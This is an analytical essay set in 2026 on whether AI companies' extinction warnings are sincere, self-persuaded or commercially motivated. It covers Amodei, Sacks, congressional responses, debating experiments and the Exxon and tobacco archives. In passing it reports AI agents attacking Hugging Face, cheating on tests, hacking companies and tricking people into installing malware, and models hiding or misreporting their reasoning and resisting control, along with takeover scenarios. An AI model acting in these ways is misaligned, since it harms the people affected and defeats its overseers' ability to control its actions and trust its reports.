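In September, after the petition, the White House changed American policy by agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The petition may not have caused the change, as the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been preparing for talks with Beijing since the spring.

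In August, the quarrel between Amodei and David Sacks turned to a prediction Amodei had allegedly made, that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that he had heard about the prediction from people he trusted. Sacks called this vision "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense".

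Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage, citing exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training spending. Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not himself denied making the prediction. Sacks also argued that any regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would have to wait for approval, he argued, while China would impose no such delay. Kahn, who reports the exchange, sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

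### The September appeals and what followed

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the petition and argued that the industry should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents might do. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

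He also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, though it also suits his interests, since his company grew enormously in the meantime.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a pace of development. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators.

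Jacob Coxon and his former colleagues warned that AI could cause extinction, and within three days of Coxon's first post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for action. Solender reports proposals ranging from a "kill switch" in every AI system to a select committee on AI. House Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and the Speaker planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

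The warnings gave some lawmakers new support for legislation they already wanted. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on a bill, and that sources thought nothing else could pass before 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon as a reason to ban superintelligence, but Common Dreams reports that he and Representative Greg Casar had begun working together on that legislation the week before.

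By 15 September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". The main result came two weeks later, when Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". Its terms include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, which is close to the first step in Amodei's plan, but it has no legal force. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which seemed to imply that nothing more was needed. The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", adopting as a boast a term that campaigners use as a warning.

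In late November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Leading Democrats demanded restrictions the next day, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Amodei's second essay followed within a week. Two of its five principles went beyond the testing he had asked for in June. One was a general limit on pace. The other, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Congress had not acted on either limit by early December.

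### Warnings as advertising

A long-standing suspicion is that such warnings serve as advertising, because a company that says its software might end the world is also saying that the software is very powerful. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January as partly "a positioning statement", and counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. He presents this as a way to push competitors to improve. It may be, but it also makes a reputation for taking danger seriously commercially valuable.

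The usual reply is that frightening people is a poor way to sell things. Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made data centres harder to build. Amodei denied being the main cause and blamed "a crisis of trust". If Baker is right, the warnings hurt the industry as a whole, though the company best known for caution might still gain at its competitors' expense.

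A company that warns about its own product can also prompt the government to take it off the market. At its May sales rate of $47 billion a year, Anthropic took in about $2.4 billion every 19 days, the length of the June suspension. If a quarter of that came from the two withdrawn models and none of their users switched to its other models, the company lost about $600 million in sales. Its sales rate still reached $65 billion a year by August, so the loss did no obvious lasting harm.

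Coxon's warning is hard to explain as advertising, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned after four months there. Andreasen (2026), in the personal newsletter *They Deleted the Brake*, quotes Coxon's denial that the warning was a marketing stunt and his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express more fear in private. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is very great, similarly complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's promise and asserts without argument that things can go well. These critics suspect Amodei of understating the danger for effect rather than exaggerating it.

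According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value above $2 trillion. The warning doesn't show whether Anthropic's executives thought catastrophe was likely. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so a claim in a prospectus carries more weight than one in an essay. However, lawyers also include remote dangers in these documents to protect the company, and an executive who thought extinction very unlikely would have approved the same sentence.

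### Rules that would burden competitors

Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture has defenders across the political spectrum. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made the fullest case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that three of Amodei's policies would protect Anthropic: limits on open-source models, complicated compliance rules and export controls on chips. He compared this to a brand-name drug company designing an approval process that makers of cheap generics could not afford. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), Carney argued that "capture" is too weak a word, because the big companies are the "father" of these rules and have no need to seize them.

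The thresholds in the June proposal partly address Miller's worry about a start-up with ten employees, because they cover only models above a certain level of computing power, which a firm of that size could not afford to train. Such firms could still suffer indirectly if they build their products on somebody else's open model. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release, even if the law treated both kinds alike. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open models, but his June proposal does not explain how the testers should deal with this difference.

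The calls for a slowdown raise a separate problem, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. If one laboratory is four months ahead of another, and both must wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, the leader is still four months ahead after both have waited. Karpf (2026) remarks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down, which he says matters even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant this to reassure other companies, but a critic would expect the leader to want its advantage preserved.

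A rule of this kind would still hurt the leader in one respect, because a Chinese developer that did not have to wait would gain three months on all the American companies each time. This fits Amodei's wish to keep chips from China, and it fits commercial self-interest and sincere fear of a Chinese lead equally well.

### A slowdown to save money

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that AI companies want to slow down because they are spending too much. Training new models is very expensive, and no company can easily stop while its competitors continue. An agreement to slow down would let all of them save money without losing customers to one another. Wimbish and Dayen call this a cartel, and they suspect that Amodei wants taxpayers' money when he says that the government needs "a stake" in AI.

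This reading fits Anthropic's published finances poorly, because the company was not in obvious financial distress when Amodei called for a slowdown. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, as Karpf notes, and by August its sales rate was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. However, those profits exclude some costs, and even a profitable company would like to lower its costs.

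OpenAI is a better candidate, though the evidence is mixed. Altman postponed the company's initial public offering, saying that OpenAI first had to be able to make confident decisions about safety. A company desperate for cash would seldom delay an offering. But he might also have feared that investors would scrutinize OpenAI's spending, and the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the same time.

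If money were the main reason, the companies should also have been trying to cut their orders for chips and data centres, which cost them far more than safety rules would save. It is also hard to see why employees who do not control the budget, such as Evan Hubinger, would risk their reputations to save the companies money. Anthropic is accused both of wanting to crush its competitors and of needing relief from them. Both could be true, but good evidence for one is usually evidence against the other. Strong sales, for example, make financial strain less likely and make it more plausible that Anthropic has a lead worth protecting.

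### Safety work in place of law

All three readings assume that warnings lead to more regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety to reduce regulation. They focus more on technical work than on talk of extinction. A company might train on synthetic data, which imitates real people's records, and claim that privacy law does not apply. Or it might publish safety tests and benchmarks so that officials come to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls and lose interest in independent oversight.

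The September accord fits this argument closely. The companies had admitted to serious failures, and the government responded by asking them to police themselves. Sacks could then present the matter as closed. The voluntary promises at Bletchley also fit, since Sunak offered testing and research while declining to legislate.

Anthropic has asked for the tests to be compulsory and for the government to have the power to act on them, which is hard to describe as avoiding regulation. Voluntary work can also prepare the way for law, because legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists, and the accord mentions future "laws or regulations". A critic who says the accord weakened oversight would need some reason to think that Trump would otherwise have accepted a binding rule, and Trump's record suggests he would not have. The danger Yew and Judge describe would be greater under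 a government that was undecided about binding rules.

### Incidents and warnings

Lawmakers may have worried about AI in 2026 because of what AI systems did, regardless of what people said about them. The table lists several of the lawmakers' responses and what had become public shortly before each one.

| Date in 2026 | What had just become public | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws | A House subcommittee's discussion turned to members' fears about AI |
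| 23 July | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 10 August | Several recent safety incidents | Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause |
| 3 September | Reports of agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies | Five state legislators urged companies to slow down |
| 8 to 11 September | Extinction warnings by Coxon and others | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |
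| 25 November | Axios' report on fears inside the laboratories | Leading Democrats demanded restrictions |

The first four responses followed a demonstration or an incident. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) and *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (TechRepublic, 2026) both make the connection explicit. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), the state legislators mentioned agents that had tried to trick people into installing malicious software. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes the proposals in Congress to fears, after the recent cyber incidents, that developers would lose control of their models.

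The longer history supports this explanation too. The Senate held three closed briefings and nine forums on AI during the 2023–2024 Congress. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that little attention followed until the news about Mythos. Warnings of extinction had been available throughout that time, but the models had become more capable.

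Even so, the largest response in the table came after a warning. Coxon's post revealed that people inside the company were frightened, but it disclosed no new attack or model. Within three days dozens of members had reacted, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had produced a bill and some letters to OpenAI. In the same week, Rozen reports, Senator Hawley wrote to OpenAI asking for details of that attack, which the company had disclosed seven weeks earlier. The warning seems to have drawn lawmakers' attention to an incident that many of them had not responded to. It might have had much less effect without the incident, and this sequence of events can't separate their effects.

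Companies also influence which incidents lawmakers hear about. Anthropic chose to disclose what Mythos could do, and another developer might have kept quiet. But some account of the attack on Hugging Face would probably have come out whatever OpenAI preferred, because Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

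Some lawmakers were worried about dangers other than extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes members who were anxious about fake pornography, chatbots handling government data, and AI that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. On 15 July, before the attack became public, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI" because it had advanced faster than he had thought possible (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

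Members of both parties saw the same incidents and heard the same warnings that year, but most who called for action in September were Democrats. Republican leaders controlled the timetable in both chambers, and many Democrats spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027 if they won a majority. Members' existing views on regulation and leaders' control over which bills got a vote probably affected the outcome more than whether an incident or a warning had alarmed members.

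## How people come to believe what it pays them to say

People can come to believe a position because they argue for it or gain from it, which is called self-persuasion. Those who accuse Dario Amodei of warning about AI to help Anthropic, or David Sacks of talking about China to help investors, usually imply instead that the speaker privately thinks something else. An executive who has come to believe a position this way is not lying and would say the same thing to a friend. But a lawmaker can learn very little from that belief if the executive would have come to hold it in that job whatever the facts were.

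### Debaters who did not choose their side

Self-persuasion is hard to observe in politics because people tend to take jobs that suit their opinions. In competitive debating, organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele used this random assignment to study 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. The 19 motions covered topical issues, such as how to regulate big technology companies.

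Debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and filled in a survey just before speaking. They filled in another after the debate, which lasted about an hour. The surveys measured three things:

- **Beliefs about facts.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.
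- **Confidence in the case.** Debaters gave the probability that teams arguing for the motion would win at least half of the parallel debates in other rooms. This left out their confidence in their own skill.
- **Donations.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

The table shows the average gap between debaters arguing for a motion and debaters arguing against it. A positive number means each group leaned towards the side it was assigned.

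| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Only the donation gap before the debate is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions. The confidence gap there was 6.9 before the debate, so it grew by about one point, not two.

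Hearing the other side for an hour did little to bring the debaters' views closer, although they could list more opposing arguments afterwards. About 80% of the gap that remained in their factual beliefs was still there the next day. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among experienced debaters and 10 among the others, but the experienced debaters were just as overconfident in their side's case. A committee that invites two opposed experts to rebut each other may learn a lot, but it should not expect either to change their views much.

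The questions about facts and confidence were bets. A debater who gave a statement a probability *p* won a cash prize with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² if it was true and 1 − *p*² if it was false, so honest answers gave the best chance of winning. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce self-persuasion. This is limited evidence of sincerity, because small exaggerations barely lowered the chance of winning. If each side moved equally, the average debater was about 3.6 percentage points from neutral. Someone who deliberately exaggerated by that much would have lowered their chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points, worth around six cents on a €50 prize. Some debaters may therefore have exaggerated out of loyalty to their side.

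The effects are also modest, averaging about a fifth of those in comparable laboratory studies, and a gap of 7 points is far smaller than the disagreement between Amodei and Sacks. But the debaters had only 15 minutes to persuade themselves and often had to argue the other side in the next round, whereas a lobbyist may argue the same case for ten years. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would keep growing over that long.

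### An adviser's own money

Debaters compete for status, but many people who advise governments are paid by someone with a stake in the advice. Schwardmann and colleagues summarise a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche in which 99 people played a financial advice game. Some advisers were offered a commission for recommending a particular asset. Those advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to pick that asset when choosing an investment for themselves. An adviser who only pretended to like the asset would have had no reason to buy it, except perhaps to avoid contradicting their own advice.

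Larger payments do not always produce more belief. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a control group did, while people paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas people paid $1 had to find another reason for what they had said. If this applies to politics, a campaigner on a modest salary at a safety charity could be more likely to come to believe their own message than a highly paid lobbyist for a chipmaker. But each comparison involved only 40 people, and their careers did not depend on the task.

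### Whether self-deception helps people deceive others

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story, and has to hide any nervousness. A listener who notices the strain may stop cooperating or punish the liar. Someone who believes the false story has nothing to hide, and will probably be treated more leniently if others discover that it is false. They also argued that self-deceivers need not keep the truth somewhere in their minds, because a person can avoid learning it by looking for welcome evidence and stopping once they have found some.

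Some experiments support parts of this account. An earlier study, *persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020), reports that people became more confident about their score on an intelligence test when they learned they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. The researchers also varied people's confidence and found that greater confidence made them more persuasive. In the debating study, judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit the side they were given.

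One objection is that people are bad at detecting lies, so liars would have little need to deceive themselves first. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most of these studies used strangers and trivial lies, and that friends who can ask questions and check the answers do better. Another objection is that false beliefs harm the people who hold them. An investor who talks himself into believing in a bad company may deceive his clients more easily, but he may also put his own savings into it.

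I think the most serious objection is that self-persuasion may have a simpler explanation. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly because they spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this. That could happen even if self-persuasion did not evolve to help people deceive others.

### Companies that hire believers

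A company can fill up with people who share its views through selection, by hiring people who already agree and keeping those who continue to agree, without persuading any of them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (Axios, 2026) reports that all candidates still go through a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. People who wanted the job for the money could presumably guess the answer the company wants, and Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

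Selection can continue after hiring if people who stop believing leave. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. So few people left that the departure of disillusioned staff can't explain much of the agreement among those who stayed. Good pay may also have kept some sceptics from leaving.

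A boss can also persuade staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* account of how Amodei leads Anthropic through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". An employee who changes their mind after one of these talks may have heard a good argument or may only want to fit in.

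Finally, employees may believe something because they have seen evidence that outsiders have not. These explanations predict different things about when a belief appears and whether it lasts.

| Explanation | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People already hold the belief | It changes little | It changes little |
| Self-persuasion | Fewer people hold it | It grows as people argue for it or acquire shares, even if they learn nothing new | It may fade once they have no stake |
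| Persuasion by leaders | Fewer people hold it | It follows what the leaders say | It may fade among new colleagues |
| Insight | Fewer people hold it | It grows when people see new evidence, and outsiders shown the same evidence agree | It lasts unless the evidence changes |

The best data would come from asking applicants for their views before a company decided whom to hire, then asking them all again each year, including those it rejected and those who later left. Opinions about AI have changed everywhere since 2021, so without the rejected applicants as a comparison, a researcher could mistake a general change for an effect of the job.

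Some people have left a record of this kind. About two weeks before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) set out his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had worked since 2019 for a foundation that was investigating whether powerful AI would come soon and be dangerous, so a salary from Anthropic cannot have caused his interest in the danger. But the foundation may have selected him for that interest or persuaded him of the danger, and he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. The post would be more useful as a baseline for judging whether his views change later.

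Former employees' views are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Jacob Coxon kept warning about AI after giving up his Anthropic shares, which counts against the idea that the shares caused his fear. But people who resign over safety are unusually worried to begin with. Some also move into work that depends on people taking the danger seriously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He has since co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

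### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

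Some of the difference may come from how the surveys worked. A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, gives the details. The company's internal poll had 1,334 responses, about a quarter of the more than 5,000 employees Nolan reports for November. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". The public survey used an online panel of 10,980 adults and did allow that answer, which 12% to 21% gave, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out, and counting them would have lowered the public figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling firm asked the public again in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

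None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 points. Sacher and colleagues think that the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, which is the insight explanation. Anthropic's staff do use AI far more than most people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But the staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI could already do. If the staff had special insight, it must have been mostly about how fast AI was improving, or about models that the public had not seen.

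Selection could also produce the whole gap. If Anthropic had recruited from a population in which 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as other people to join, stay and answer the survey. But Anthropic recruits mostly from people who already take AI seriously, and if 70% of that group held the belief, believers would need to be only about four times as likely. Self-persuasion could have contributed too, since staff who expect great things from AI also have reason to expect their shares to gain value. A single survey can't separate these explanations, because staff would be more optimistic than the public under any of them.

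The staff's forecast now looks good. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. This makes it more likely that the staff knew something the public did not. But people who joined the company in 2021 because they already expected rapid progress would also have been right.

The question was also about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be dangerous. Someone who expects a cure for cancer by 2030 and someone who expects a disaster could both have answered yes. The 91% therefore does not directly measure how many of Anthropic's staff believe the catastrophic-risk narrative.

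### Fears about unreleased models

A November report comes closer to that question. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees thought their companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release, relying on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

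Financial interest does not explain these fears well. A company earns much less from a model it cannot sell, and employees who own shares would lose money if investors took the fears seriously. Several employees told Mills that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, so these employees were not just repeating their leaders.

Insight is a stronger explanation here than in the survey, because the sources described particular behaviour that people inside the companies could have observed. But selection could also have played a part, both in who was hired and in who spoke to the reporter. The companies hired many people who already expected AI to become hard to control, and such people may interpret an ambiguous test as confirmation. The most worried employees then had the strongest reason to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources, some of them from outside the companies,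 cannot show how common the fear is among many thousands of staff. Self-persuasion is also possible, since a safety researcher who explains every day why a model is dangerous is in much the same position as a debater.

The companies could find out more without publishing secrets. They could give employees access to a new model on different, randomly chosen dates and survey their views before and after. If those who had used the model became more worried than those still waiting, access would be the likely cause. In September the companies agreed to let in outside evaluators, who could provide another test, especially if some began as sceptics. If evaluators who owned no shares saw the same results and reached the same conclusion, it would be much harder to attribute the employees' fears to their employers' influence.

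### Investors and officials who fear losing the race

Many investors and officials believe that strict AI regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, and they may have come to believe it in the same ways. Owning something can influence an investor even if they never have to argue for it. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Di Tella and others in which squatters received legal title to their land almost at random, and those who got titles became more favourable to free markets. Someone who owns shares in American AI companies might likewise become more receptive to the idea that the country's safety depends on those companies.

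Selection works in the other direction, with beliefs influencing who acquires a financial stake. People who already think that America must win the race are more likely to buy those shares, and a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI is unlikely to hire a partner who thinks those investments are a mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his argument about the contest with China before he started his fund, so profits from the fund can't have produced the belief, though they may have made it harder to give up.

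Investors may also have insight into parts of the claim that regulation would lose the race. They see companies' accounts and hear founders complain about compliance, so they may know better than a senator what a testing rule would cost. They have no obvious advantage in judging whether China is trying to build general AI first. Officials who read secret intelligence may be better placed to judge China's aims, but not the cost of a rule. Supporting the claim takes both kinds of knowledge, and a speaker who has one may be tempted to sound equally sure about the other.

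It would help to know what investors thought about regulation before they bought their shares and after they sold them. Some people have to sell investments when they enter government, which removes part of their financial interest but not their knowledge. If their views softened over the following year, that would suggest the shares had mattered. If their views stayed the same, selection or insight would be a more likely explanation, although new officials also have a reason to say what the president wants to hear.

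Presidents choose senior officials partly for their views, so an administration that opposes regulation will include many people who sincerely believe that regulation helps China. Once in office, they have to defend that position in hearings and interviews.

Career officials may offer the best comparison, because they stay when presidents change. Staff at the Commerce Department had to defend limits on chip sales to China under Biden, and then sales of Nvidia's H200 there under Trump. They didn't choose the new policy, much as debaters don't choose their side. If an anonymous survey found that their private views had moved with the policy more than those of similar officials in other departments, self-persuasion would be a good explanation, unless they had also received new intelligence about China.

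## Comparing private records with public statements

Private records can expose people who say things they don't believe. If executives tell Congress that a danger is urgent but tell one another that it is remote, they are probably misleading Congress. Comparing private and public statements can't identify people who have persuaded themselves that their public claims are true. Researchers have used this method most thoroughly on an oil company.

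### What ExxonMobil wrote for different readers

In 2015 journalists published internal documents in which Exxon's scientists discussed global warming. The company said reporters had cherry-picked them, and told people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They collected 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles.

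For each document, they recorded whether the writer acknowledged or doubted that warming is real, that humans cause it, that its effects are serious, and that it can be solved. To avoid counting ordinary scientific caution as deceit, they excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents published up to 1990, and doubts about the human cause up to 1995, the years when the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion. One researcher coded every document. Both then separately coded the same 36 randomly chosen documents, and they agreed on the overall position on warming and its cause 89% of the time.

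Of the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that warming is real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, made three objections to the study, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He said that the researchers had compared Exxon's private documents with Mobil's advertisements, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also said that they had used only a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection that the campaign group Greenpeace had put together, and that a review of the study had questioned its method. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid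 for that review and that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change.

For their 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes also searched again, this time through 1,448 advertisements. The table combines their new count of advertorials with the original figures for other documents. It counts only documents that took a position, and only acknowledgements without added doubt.

| Documents | Acknowledge that warming is real and human-caused | Acknowledge that its effects are serious |
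|---|---|---|
| Internal | 16 of 20 | 6 of 17 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 39 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Other publications | 23 of 35 | 10 of 22 |
| Advertorials, 1989–2004 | 8 of 39 | 4 of 27 |

The larger search answers the complaint about Greenpeace's selection. The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies is stronger, because what Exxon knew doesn't show that Mobil misled people. Supran and Oreskes did find a 1983 Mobil report that described possible warming of 1.7 to 3.3°C and warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels, but the report also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty". The merged company's advertisements are better evidence, because ExxonMobil had both companies' research when it told readers in 2000 that climate models were "unreliable".

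The dates also weaken the comparison. Only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position on the cause of warming come from the years of the advertorials, so in theory Exxon's managers could have changed their minds in between. That is unlikely, since the company's scientists went on acknowledging the problem in journals. The contrast over whether the effects would be serious is also much weaker than the headline figures suggest, because eight of the 17 internal documents on that subject mixed acknowledgement with doubt.

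In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes later compared the forecasts the company's scientists had reported with the warming that followed. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers from 1977 to 2003, and counted a projection as accurate if its difference from observed warming was within the margin of error. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists predicted.

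This shows that the company had good information. It is weaker evidence of whether managers were sincere, because they could have believed a bad forecast or distrusted a good one. The researchers are not neutral. Two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study. But they published their coding rules and quotations, so sceptics can check the work.

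### What the tobacco files added

Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents in the 1990s. This made selective leaking much less of a problem, because researchers could search the files for documents that helped the companies as well as ones that hurt them.

The files also contained statements of intent, such as the line "doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The company's general counsel wrote in 1963 that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive and six other tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major tobacco companies had defrauded the public.

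Oil and tobacco companies played down a danger that their own staff took seriously. Critics of AI companies often suspect the opposite, that executives play up a danger in public that they don't fear in private. Researchers could use the same method to detect either, by coding each document for how likely the writer thought a catastrophe was, or how close China was, and comparing what people told colleagues with what they told senators. It would be harder to decide which doubts were reasonable, because no body like the UN's climate panel has settled the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no AI company's files are nearly as open as those of the oil and tobacco companies.

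### OpenAI's founders in private

The largest public collection of private AI records comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a charity, and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a business without his knowledge. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's non-profit foundation and both men removed. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reports that his claim against Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also failed.

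The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* explains that the case ended without a ruling on the merits. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether the founders were honest, and readers have to judge that from the records.

OpenAI's founders' private statements about the dangers of AI mostly match their public ones. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk wrote in early 2016 that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders said publicly that AI could do society enormous damage if people built or used it badly.

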